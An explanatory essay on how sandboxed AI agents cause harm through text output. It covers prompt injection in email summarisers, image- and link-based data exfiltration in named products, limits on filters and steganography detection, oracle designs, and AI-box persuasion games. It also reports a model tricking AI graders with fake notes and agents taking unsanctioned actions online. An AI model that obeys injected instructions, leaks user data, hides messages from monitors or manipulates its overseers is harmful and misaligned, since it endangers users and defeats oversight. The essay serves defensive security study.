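# How a sandboxed AI agent can still cause harm through the text it writes

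## What a sandbox stops, and who or what reads the text that leaves it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, usually by running code, opening files and using the web. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so developers often run them in a sandbox, an enclosure that stops a program from reaching networks, files or tools outside it. The agent's answers still leave the sandbox, because the agent would be useless without them. Its text output is everything it writes that leaves the sandbox, including code, links and formatting marks. This text can cause damage that the agent could not have done itself when an app displays it, a person believes it or another program takes it as input.

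### What a sandbox closes off

Sandboxes are older than AI agents. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists several definitions. One dates back to a March 2000 bulletin and uses the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, as its example. Under these definitions, software in a sandbox can use only the resources that someone has authorised it to use.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, sorts isolation for AI agents along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model may call and whether it may run code. Host isolation keeps the model from breaking into the machine it runs on, and network isolation controls what it can contact. Using only one of these gives little protection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, on the company's coding agent Claude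 Code, explains that an agent with an open network could send out any private file it can read, and an agent with unrestricted access to the file system could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

A fully sandboxed agent is closed on all three axes. It receives and produces text, but has no tools or network access. This limiting case is useful because any harm the agent still does must come through the text it writes.

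*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that a sandbox works only if it mediates every relevant effect, and that a single unfiltered communication channel makes its protection incomplete. The agent's answer is a channel that designers leave open on purpose. In AISI's toolkit, the model runs outside the sandbox and only the commands it issues run inside. Anthropic similarly moved the loop that runs its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, out of the agent's virtual machine so that Claude could still talk to the user when the machine failed to start, as *How we contain Claude across products* explains.

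A sandbox also doesn't prevent an agent from learning about its surroundings. In a 2026 test, AISI cut off an agent's external network access, apart from a connection to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its environment. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and pieced together a timeline of the team's research. It had tools for exploring, which a fully sandboxed agent lacks. But even an agent without tools can use the information in its input, and an assistant that reads someone's mail receives a lot of it.

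Output-side controls filter the text an agent has written, restrict its form, or limit what anyone may do with it. Restricting the form lowers the channel capacity, which is the most information an output can carry to its recipient. An agent that may answer only yes or no conveys at most one bit per answer. Other defences screen what the agent reads, and some products use both kinds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans incoming material for hostile instructions and a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision.

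### Three recipients and one mailbox

A single sentence can reach users, developers and other agents, and Rehberger (2024) observed in *Trust No AI*, a collection of flaws in real AI products, that untrustworthy output is a problem for all three.

Suppose an AI assistant with no network access summarises a manager's mailbox. Office software gives it the morning's messages as text. The manager reads the summary in the mail app, which also copies it into the firm's ticketing system, where jobs are tracked. One message contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI reading it to report that the staff lunch has moved from Thursday to Friday. The lunch is still on Thursday, but the assistant writes in the summary that it is on Friday.

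The mail app renders the summary, turning text and formatting marks into what the manager sees. If the summary is a plain sentence, nothing more happens. But rendering can also include fetching images from the web, and an image address in the summary could carry private data out over the app's own connection. Exfiltration is security researchers' term for private data reaching someone not entitled to it. The leak is zero-click if the victim doesn't have to act on a link or message, and one-click if the victim has to follow a link.

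The manager is the operator, the person who gives the agent work and reads, approves or acts on its answers. After reading the summary, the manager emails forty people about Friday, which the assistant could not have done itself.

The ticketing system is a downstream system, meaning any program or AI model that takes the agent's text as input. It opens a job to rebook the room, and an automatic rule cancels Thursday's booking, possibly before anyone has read the text. Other downstream systems run an agent's text as code, pass it to a second model, or train on it. Anthropic points out that a planted instruction gains credibility as it moves through a chain of agents if the main agent trusts a helper agent's report more than it would trust a raw web page because the report came from within its own system.

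OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A fully sandboxed agent has no sink, but the mail app, the manager and the ticketing system that receive its text each have one. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the harm in the lunch example, because the harmful act happens outside the sandbox and uses the recipient's powers.

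### Where the harmful text comes from

An outsider put the wrong day into the summary by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an AI reads so that the AI follows them as if its user had given them. According to Rehberger, the company Preamble found the weakness and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, and the software developer Simon Willison named it.

This happens because a developer joins the application's instructions and outside material into one prompt, then treats the answer as if the model had kept the two apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate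 has no access to the system and only writes text that the system later processes.

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, and they can force it to treat a given piece of text as data only. A language model makes no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. The recommended response is to limit the damage, for instance by giving a model that processes a stranger's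 email no more privileges than the stranger has.

The mailbox assistant already satisfies that rule because it has no privileges, but its text goes to a manager who has many.

Injected instructions have become subtler. Early ones were blunt orders, while the most effective recent ones, according to OpenAI, resemble social engineering, in which a bad request is hidden in a plausible situation. One email of this type from 2025 worked in half of the tests. Instructions can also come through the user. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste in a routine-looking prompt that also told Claude to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had entered the request.

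Attacks like the mailbox example have been found in real email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages analysed by the security firm Barracuda. They carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI that summarises the inbox. If the person overlooked the message, the assistant might present it as urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text instructed the AI to add a fake priority item changing a supplier's payment details. The firm did not say how large the campaign was.

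The security company Forcepoint ran a summariser ten times on a clean email and ten times on a tampered one. Every summary of the tampered email contained a false amount of €46,200 and a false date, and left out the real deadline. No summary of the clean email had these faults. Forcepoint's researcher concluded that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions, but ReversingLabs described the set-up as a single summariser with no safeguards, and a test of one such summariser is not enough to show that.

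In a public contest, by contrast, more than 6,000 attack messages failed. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited strangers to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model trained to resist such attacks, and had explicit orders never to reveal the file. The contest is therefore a poor guide to the lunch example, because a summariser is supposed to report a changed date. Persistent attackers also succeed more often: on one prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic put the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

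Harmful text can also come from the model's own aims, with no outsider involved. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In their example, which involves only text, the system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include even a bias that training has made instinctive. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. By November, Kovacs (2026) had reported a case at least close to this in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, in which a research model at OpenAI tried to trick downstream AI graders with fake written notes.

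The assistant might also have made a plain error, such as misreading a message about next week's lunch. Shah and colleagues count harm as a mistake when the system did not know that its output would lead to it. Anthropic separates honest mistakes from overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help and goes further than the user would approve. That difference matters more for an agent that can delete files than for one that can only write, where both mostly result in a wrong or unwise sentence. A user deliberately asking for something harmful is a separate problem, usually called misuse, in which the text reaches the person who wanted it.

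The manager cannot tell from the word "Friday" which of these happened. The cause matters to whoever designs the defences, because a scanner for hidden instructions will never catch a misread date. A rule that the ticketing system may not cancel bookings unless a person approves works in every case.

### Leaks that are failures of the sandbox

Some leaks from a sandboxed agent bypass its text output. If an agent uses its browsing tool to send private data to an attacker's site, the sandbox either failed to block network access or never restricted it. The sandbox has also failed if the agent escapes through a flaw in its container, the isolated environment in which its code runs. Checking the agent's answers would not prevent either failure.

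In many reported "AI leaks", the data leaves through a browser or another tool rather than through the text the AI writes. Willison's running list of exfiltration attacks, 45 posts long, includes a good number of these. In a case from July 2026, a researcher got Claude's web-fetching tool to leak a user's name, home city and employer, a flaw Anthropic has since fixed. The list also includes leaks through the AI's output. In January 2026 Willison described how a hidden instruction in one email had caused the mail assistant Superhuman AI to leak the contents of dozens of other emails through a displayed image. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

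Some cases are hard to classify. Claude Cowork could contact only addresses on an allow-list, which had to include Anthropic's own service. A malicious file caused the agent to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. It is still better to class this as a sandbox failure, because the agent made the transfer itself and nobody had to display, read or run anything it wrote. Anthropic also made its fix in the sandbox, adding a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credentials.

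AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* found that models could often break out of misconfigured containers when asked to. Miner's *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (2026) sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into four kinds of failure and traced three of them to weak infrastructure. Agents can also act against people without escaping. On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations online. AISI had deliberately given those agents internet access, as Cyber Daily reported.

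### What each kind of evidence can show

Five kinds of evidence bear on the harms an agent can cause through text. A theoretical result applies wherever its assumptions hold, but it does not show whether real systems meet them. A vulnerability report shows that an attack worked on a particular product, usually without giving a meaningful rate. Laboratory experiments do measure rates, but only for the models and attacks the researchers chose. Randomised trials assign people by chance to read AI text or something else. This isolates the effect of the text, though often in a simpler setting than ordinary life. Field observation covers real use but misses whatever nobody noticed.

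Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* compares two results for the same model and mode that can appear to contradict each other. A test commissioned by Anthropic found no successful injection in 72 scenarios run ten times each, while Rehberger's main attack, published in August 2026, worked in three of five runs. The results can both be right, since a test measures only the attacks it includes and five runs are far too few to establish a general rate. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l’IA d’entreprise* (2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection as of May 2026. That is mildly reassuring, though people who read an altered summary often have no reason to report anything.

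## Theory: how much a limit on output can guarantee

Computer scientists asked what an untrusted program can pass to the outside world long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson describes a customer who runs someone else's program, which he calls a service, on private data. The service may leak that data to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong result, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can pass information only to its caller.

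### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other memory that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are ones the service has a proper reason to use. His example was the bill, which the service's owner has to see. The service could encode some of the customer's data in it. Covert channels are things that nobody intended to carry information. For instance, a service can slow the whole machine down, and another program can read a message from the changes in speed.

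Fairly simple techniques close the storage channels, once the designers have found every place where the system stores anything. For the other two kinds, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. If the customer works out the bill from a published price list, the service can't hide anything in it. Masking a covert channel may mean slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic, which can waste a lot of computing resources. A less wasteful option is to accept some leakage and limit the amount. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak through it to "a few bits or tens of bits".

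Lampson didn't rank the three kinds of channel. The covert ones seem hardest to control in his setting, but for an AI agent the legitimate channel is harder, because masking doesn't work on it. A customer can compute a bill in advance, but anyone who could compute the agent's answer in advance wouldn't need to ask. Lampson's problem also excludes the answer itself, since a confined service may tell its caller anything. In the mailbox example, the caller is the manager, and the harm comes through the answer. Lampson treated this as a separate danger, a service that does not perform as advertised, and saw no general technical solution to it short of certifying the program.

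In the 1980s the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computer systems gave figures for acceptable leakage. Developers who wanted one of the higher ratings had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the criteria, classed rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, since closing them could slow the system for everyone. Where possible, a system also had to be able to log the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

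These thresholds are rates, so the total leak depends on how long the channel stays open. At 1 bit per second, 86,400 bits can leak in a day, enough for more than 4,000 six-digit codes. An agent's written answers can carry far more than that. A page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits at eight bits per character, although sensible prose carries less information than that.

### Counting the bits

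Suppose an agent may reply only with one of N permitted outputs. Its reply then carries at most log₂ N bits, whatever the agent intends and whoever is working with it. The limit follows from an identity that Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, uses:

H(X) + D(X‖U) = log₂ N

H(X), the entropy of the output X, is the average information in it. D(X‖U), the relative entropy between X and a uniform choice U, measures how far the N outputs are from being equally likely. Relative entropy is never negative, so H(X) is at most log₂ N, with equality only if all N outputs are equally likely. An output can reveal at most H(X) bits about a secret.

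A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it holds log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. A choice among 1,024 options carries 10 bits. Two such choices allow 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations, just enough to cover every code. A one-gigabyte file holds 8 billion bits and would need 800 million of these choices, or about 25 years at one choice per second.

| Permitted outputs | Bits per reply | Replies needed for a six-digit code | Replies needed for a one-gigabyte file |
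|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 8 billion |
| 32 | 5 | 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 800 million |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | about 400 million |

So a tight limit on output can keep a large file in, but it is much less useful for a password.

The calculation is right only if N includes everything the recipient can observe. If the agent can stay silent as well as answer yes or no, there are three possible outcomes, which can carry up to 1.58 bits. If it can choose when to reply, the delay carries information too, as in Lampson's covert channels. The recipient's prior knowledge also matters, because someone who has narrowed a password down to a thousand candidates needs only 10 more bits to identify it.

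Limiting the number of bits an agent can output protects secrets, but it does very little to prevent harm from false answers. That harm depends on what the recipient does with the answer, which has no fixed relation to the number of bits. Choosing between Thursday and Friday takes one bit, and in the mailbox example the wrong choice misinformed forty people. An agent that can only approve or reject payments can approve a fraudulent one with a single bit. An agent limited to zero bits would always give the same answer, so it would be useless.

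### Detecting hidden messages

A developer could instead let the agent write freely and check its text for hidden messages. Hiding a message so that nobody notices it is there is called steganography, and Cachin proved a limit on how well any inspector can detect it. The proof uses a standard puzzle in which two prisoners plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden knows everything about their method except the secret key they share.

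The warden can accuse an innocent letter, with probability α, or miss a hidden message, with probability β. Let ε be an upper bound on the relative entropy between innocent letters and letters with something hidden in them, so that a small ε means the two are statistically alike. Cachin's theorem ties the two error rates together, and for a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner (α = 0) it gives:

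β ≥ 2^(−ε)

With ε = 0.1, this warden misses a hidden message at least 93% of the time. With ε = 0, the two kinds of letter have identical statistics, so the warden learns nothing from reading them about which is which, regardless of skill or computing power.

Imperfect hiding becomes easier to detect with more letters. If a prisoner hides something in each of n independent letters, the lowest achievable miss rate falls roughly as 2^(−nε), so at ε = 0.1 a hundred letters could lower it to about one in a thousand.

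The theorem doesn't show that an AI agent can hide messages this well. Whether one can depends on the statistics of innocent text, and nobody has an exact model of those for human writing. Cachin acknowledged this limitation. In the model, random bits can hide a message perfectly if innocent messages are random bits too, but no real warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. The theorem also assumes that the warden only reads the letters, so a warden who reworded each one before delivering it would need a different analysis.

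I would be wrong, then, to treat inspection and a capacity limit as interchangeable.

 A capacity limit still holds for messages that no inspector could ever detect.

### Filters that judge meaning

Developers more often want a filter to block text, such as instructions for a crime, because of what it means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) call this semantic censorship, and argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do it reliably. Syntactic censorship instead blocks text because of its form, for instance if it contains banned words.

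Part of Glukhov and colleagues' case concerns programs. Under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, no general procedure can take any program and correctly decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. A filter that must pass exactly the harmless programs a model writes would have to make this kind of decision. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't technically apply to real computers, though malware detection is hard in practice too. It also doesn't rule out a strict filter that rejects every program it cannot verify as harmless, which would block all harmful programs but also many harmless ones.

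Their other argument does cover outputs of limited length. A disguised version of a forbidden text is just as harmful when the recipient can undo the disguise, so a consistent filter must forbid that version too. If the model can apply any disguise a user asks for, and the filter cannot determine which disguises the user can undo, then any innocent-looking text might be a forbidden text in disguise, so the filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

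The argument is weakest in its step from "might be forbidden" to "must be blocked". Filters used in practice are allowed some errors, and the theorem doesn't give an error rate for them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Attackers rarely know exactly which outputs a filter permits, and models make mistakes with complicated instructions, though far fewer now than in 2023. The strict result covers only filters that check the output alone, not those that also check the user's request. They did not study filters that examine a model's internal workings.

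The argument also works only if the recipient can decode the disguised text. An attacker collecting stolen data can do this, but the manager in the mailbox example can't. A false lunch date misleads the manager only if it is written in plain words, which a filter can also read. However, the filter can't check the date because it doesn't have the correct one.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful. A filter that checks one answer at a time never checks the assembled result. In the extreme case, a user with only two permitted outputs could extract any text one bit at a time, as the top row of the table implies. In practice the user has to know how the pieces fit together, which is sometimes the hard part.

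They allow one exception, a fixed list of approved inputs and outputs, which turns the model into a large lookup table. A provider could then check every combination in advance, but three replies from a list of 1,024 already make more than a billion combinations. They recommend treating this as a security problem and using access controls, which restrict what untrusted text can reach.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filtering. Their main result concerns prompt filters and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. A harmful request could be hidden in such a puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time solves the puzzle and obeys the request, while a much faster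 filter cannot detect the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which this happens. The difference in speed is realistic, since a filter that needed as much computation as the model would defeat its purpose.

The barrier remains even when the filter can reword prompts, if someone can build a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) that survives the same rewording.

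Their theorem on outputs is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this standard, which represents real-world outcomes. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients.

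These proofs show that bad cases exist. In each proof, the researchers built the model to defeat the filter, and in the output theorem they also built the standard of harm. Ball and colleagues admit that such models may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

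That is a fair warning, but Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety is broader than their theorems. The theorems show that no filter works for every possible model. A filter may still work well on a particular model, and only tests can show how well. Ball and colleagues also note that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to judge. It is easy to check a reply for web addresses that are not on an allow-list, but much harder to judge whether a business plan is fair.

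### Oracles with no reason or no means to manipulate

A filter restricts a system's output without changing its aims. Researchers studying "oracle AI", a system that can only answer questions, try to design the aims and the permitted answers together. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Even a perfectly isolated oracle might use its answers to get itself released, for example through bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence.

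*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. The oracle therefore gives such an answer. The paper proposes two designs that prevent this.

The counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate anyone, because it earns nothing when people read its answers. It works as follows:

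1. A user asks about a quantity F that an automated system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o. With some small probability an "erasure" happens.
3. In an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. The automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

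The reward for an answer o is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity the oracle is predicting, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². Since the oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it. An answer that persuaded someone to open the box would earn nothing, because that person would have read it.

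Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual oracle with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come exactly true, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have an incentive to inflate them. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict profits when its forecasts were not published, with an error that fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not fall to zero because it still predicted what profits would be if nobody read them.

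That is the design's main drawback, though it is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning.

This design has other drawbacks. The automated system has to check the answer without anyone reading it, and it must be safe from manipulation. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone runs the trial even after an erasure. Users also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, since the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

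A low-bandwidth oracle may still have an incentive to manipulate its readers, but its output is too limited for it to do so. Its designers either list the permitted answers, none of which could lead to its release, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the strictest version, it can answer only yes or no. The oracle must also be designed to maximize only the reward for its current answer, since otherwise it could split a dangerous message across several answers that look harmless.

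In this design, people always read the answer, so a forecast can again be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share and make the answer true. The design therefore suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. It can also handle some questions of judgement, such as which of several research projects to fund. The oracle picks one project, the users fund it and another chosen at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out.

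Combining answers can undo the protection. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that break down into small parts, each of which can be checked before the next one starts.

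Both designs are meant to be safe only in the narrow sense that the oracle does not persuade people to release it. A yes-or-no oracle meets that standard but can still wrongly approve a payment. The counterfactual design also works only if training has produced a system that pursues the reward its designers specified, and it does not protect against an outsider who inserts false information into the question.

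### The AI-box role-plays

Armstrong and O'Rourke simply assume that some answer would get the oracle released. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had tried to make the same point with the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays an AI in a box and another plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. He meant the protocol to reflect the claim that a superhuman AI could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

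*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, summarises the rules. The AI player and the gatekeeper talk by text for two hours. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into a release does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time and wins by not releasing the AI.

Yudkowsky won the first two games. According to his *Shut up and do the impossible*, the second was a $20 bet against someone who could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI might say to get out. People then offered thousands of dollars for a game. Yudkowsky played three more, won one, lost two and stopped. The encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment* quotes his explanation: "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose."

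Other players' results are just as mixed. The player Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment Again! (And won—Twice!)*. *AI Persuasion*, an index of posts on LessWrong, where many players wrote up their games, also lists posts in which Tuxedage reported three losses. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

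These games are hard to learn much from. Under the original rules the players publish only the result, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeeper or whether it would work on anyone else. People who volunteer for a two-hour argument about releasing an AI are also probably more interested in such arguments than most people. Players may be more inclined to write up a surprising win than a dull loss. Tuxedage advised against playing with friends, partly because an AI player who knows the gatekeeper can tailor arguments to them.

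The games are artificial in ways that could overstate or understate how persuasive a real AI would be. Nothing real happens if the gatekeeper gives in, which makes giving in easier. The rules also forbid the gatekeeper from thinking overnight or asking colleagues, which a real gatekeeper could do, as a reader of one losing player's account pointed out. But a human plays the AI, and a future system might argue better. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, therefore counts the games among the evidence for a lower bound on what persuasion can achieve, while warning that the techniques might depend on the set-up. The games show that some people will give in to text alone under these rules. Randomised trials have since directly measured how often real AI systems change people's minds.

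## Vulnerability reports: data leaked when an app displays images and links

Unlike the AI-box games, some leaks don't depend on persuading a person, because the app that displays an agent's answer contacts the internet by itself. Since 2023, security researchers have reported such leaks in more than a dozen AI products.

### How displaying an answer can send data

Chat assistants usually write in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate bold type, links and images. To show an image, the model writes only the image's web address. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that the app converts the notation into part of a web page, and the browser then requests the image from that address without the user doing anything.

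A web server receives the full address that a visitor requests, and usually logs it. Addresses can include extra text after the server's name, which websites use for things like search terms. An attacker can use a hidden instruction to make the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with private data from the conversation in that extra text. When the app requests the image, the attacker can read the data in the server's log, even if the server doesn't send back a picture.

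In the mailbox example, loading such an image could leak a line from someone else's email. The manager's mail app requests the image, so the leak happens without a breach of the sandbox around the model.

A web address can hold far more than a password. In the Bing Chat demonstration, the leaked data included a summary about 200 characters long. At eight bits per character, that is up to 1,600 bits, enough for 80 six-digit codes. A hijacked assistant can leak more by adding another image to its next answer.

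Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. A sandbox is supposed to remove the third, but an app that loads images from anywhere restores it. Willison thinks blocking the ways to send data out is generally the easiest defence, since an assistant that can't read private data or incoming mail isn't much use.

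A fully sandboxed assistant can leak only what someone has put into its input. Many of the agents in these reports could also look things up, which made the leaks worse. For example, instructions hidden in the source code of a public project could make GitLab Duo, a chatbot for programmers, use a tool to open a private code change and then leak the contents through an image in the text it wrote. GitLab fixed the flaw in 2025 by restricting links and images to trusted addresses.

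Links can also trigger the request. Many messaging apps fetch a page as soon as someone posts a link to it, so that they can show a preview. Images and previews can therefore usually leak data without a click (a zero-click leak), while an ordinary link leaks it only if a person clicks (a one-click leak). Rehberger treats these as separate scenarios, although the address can contain the same stolen data in all three.

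### Bing Chat and the products that followed

Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak in Microsoft's Bing Chat on 8 April 2023. Bing Chat could read the web page the user had open, so a comment or advertisement on that page could hijack the chatbot and steal other text from the page. In his demonstration, he delayed the leak by two more turns of conversation to show that the attacker kept control.

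Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June, 68 days after his report, that it had fixed the problem. His earlier attacks no longer worked. He also noticed that Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that limits which sites the browser can load a page's material from. The policy allowed images from only four Bing addresses. He was observing from outside, so Microsoft may have made other changes he couldn't see.

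S. Roman described the same weakness in ChatGPT in a 2023 post that Rehberger cites. By December 2024 Rehberger had found it in eleven products. Five were Google's (Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab), three were Microsoft's (Bing Chat, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat), and the others were ChatGPT, Claude and the chat service Discord.

Fixing one product evidently did little to protect the next, even within one company. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, blocked images from untrusted sites in Copilot Chat in 2024, about a year after Microsoft made much the same change to Bing Chat. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison described the Copilot Chat flaw as the same vulnerability "we see time and time again".

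This type of leak recurs because the fault is in the display software, and each app has its own. Retraining a model may make it less likely to write an address that leaks data, but it doesn't change what the app does with such an address, so the same model can be safe in one app and leak data in another. Anthropic fixed the image leak in Claude in 2023, but Rehberger later found a leak of the same type in Claude's iPhone app, which Anthropic fixed in December 2024.

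In 2025 the flaw was found in coding agents, which often have access to unpublished source code and passwords. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes the flaw in Amp, an agent made by Sourcegraph. A demonstration Rehberger had made long before worked on Amp as well. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes the same flaw, which the security firm found in the coding assistant Continue. The Continue team released corrected versions.

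Business software had similar problems. Salesforce's AI agent could leak details of potential customers after reading instructions that a stranger had entered in a public enquiry form. Salesforce fixed this in 2025. That year Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak, a flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, leak data without the user clicking anything.

### Links that a person has to click

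An app that blocks outside images may still display links. In February 2024 Rehberger found a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot that depended on a link. A phishing email contained instructions for the assistant, which searched the user's inbox for sensitive information and wrote a link whose address contained that information. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

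Images can leak data because the app requests their addresses automatically, and a developer can change that behaviour for every user at once. A link sends a request only if the user clicks it, so the outcome depends on the user's judgement, which varies with the person, the link's wording and how busy they are.

The user is also badly placed to make that decision. People have learned to distrust links in unexpected emails, but this link arrives in an answer they asked for, from an assistant their employer provides. In the 2024 Copilot case, the link's address contained data stolen from the inbox, but that data was invisible on the screen. A careful user might have noticed only that the website was unfamiliar.

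Amazon closed a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer rendering links, so users don't have to decide whether to click them. This also makes it harder for people to check the assistant's sources. Products that still render links carry some of the risk, and one-click leaks have continued to appear. Underhill (2026) describes one from June 2026 in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

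Reports on one-click leaks also omit how many people would click, which is the most important number. A researcher's demonstration shows that clicking the link leaks the data, but not whether an ordinary user would click it.

### Link previews and messages to oneself

Link previews in messaging apps were fairly harmless before AI agents existed, because the person who pasted a link had chosen to share it. An agent's link may contain data that nobody chose to share. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (August 2024), Willison drew attention to this risk in Slack and Discord ("unfurling" a link means making a preview of it). He credited Rehberger with pointing out that software can defend against this by turning off previews for the links it posts to Slack.

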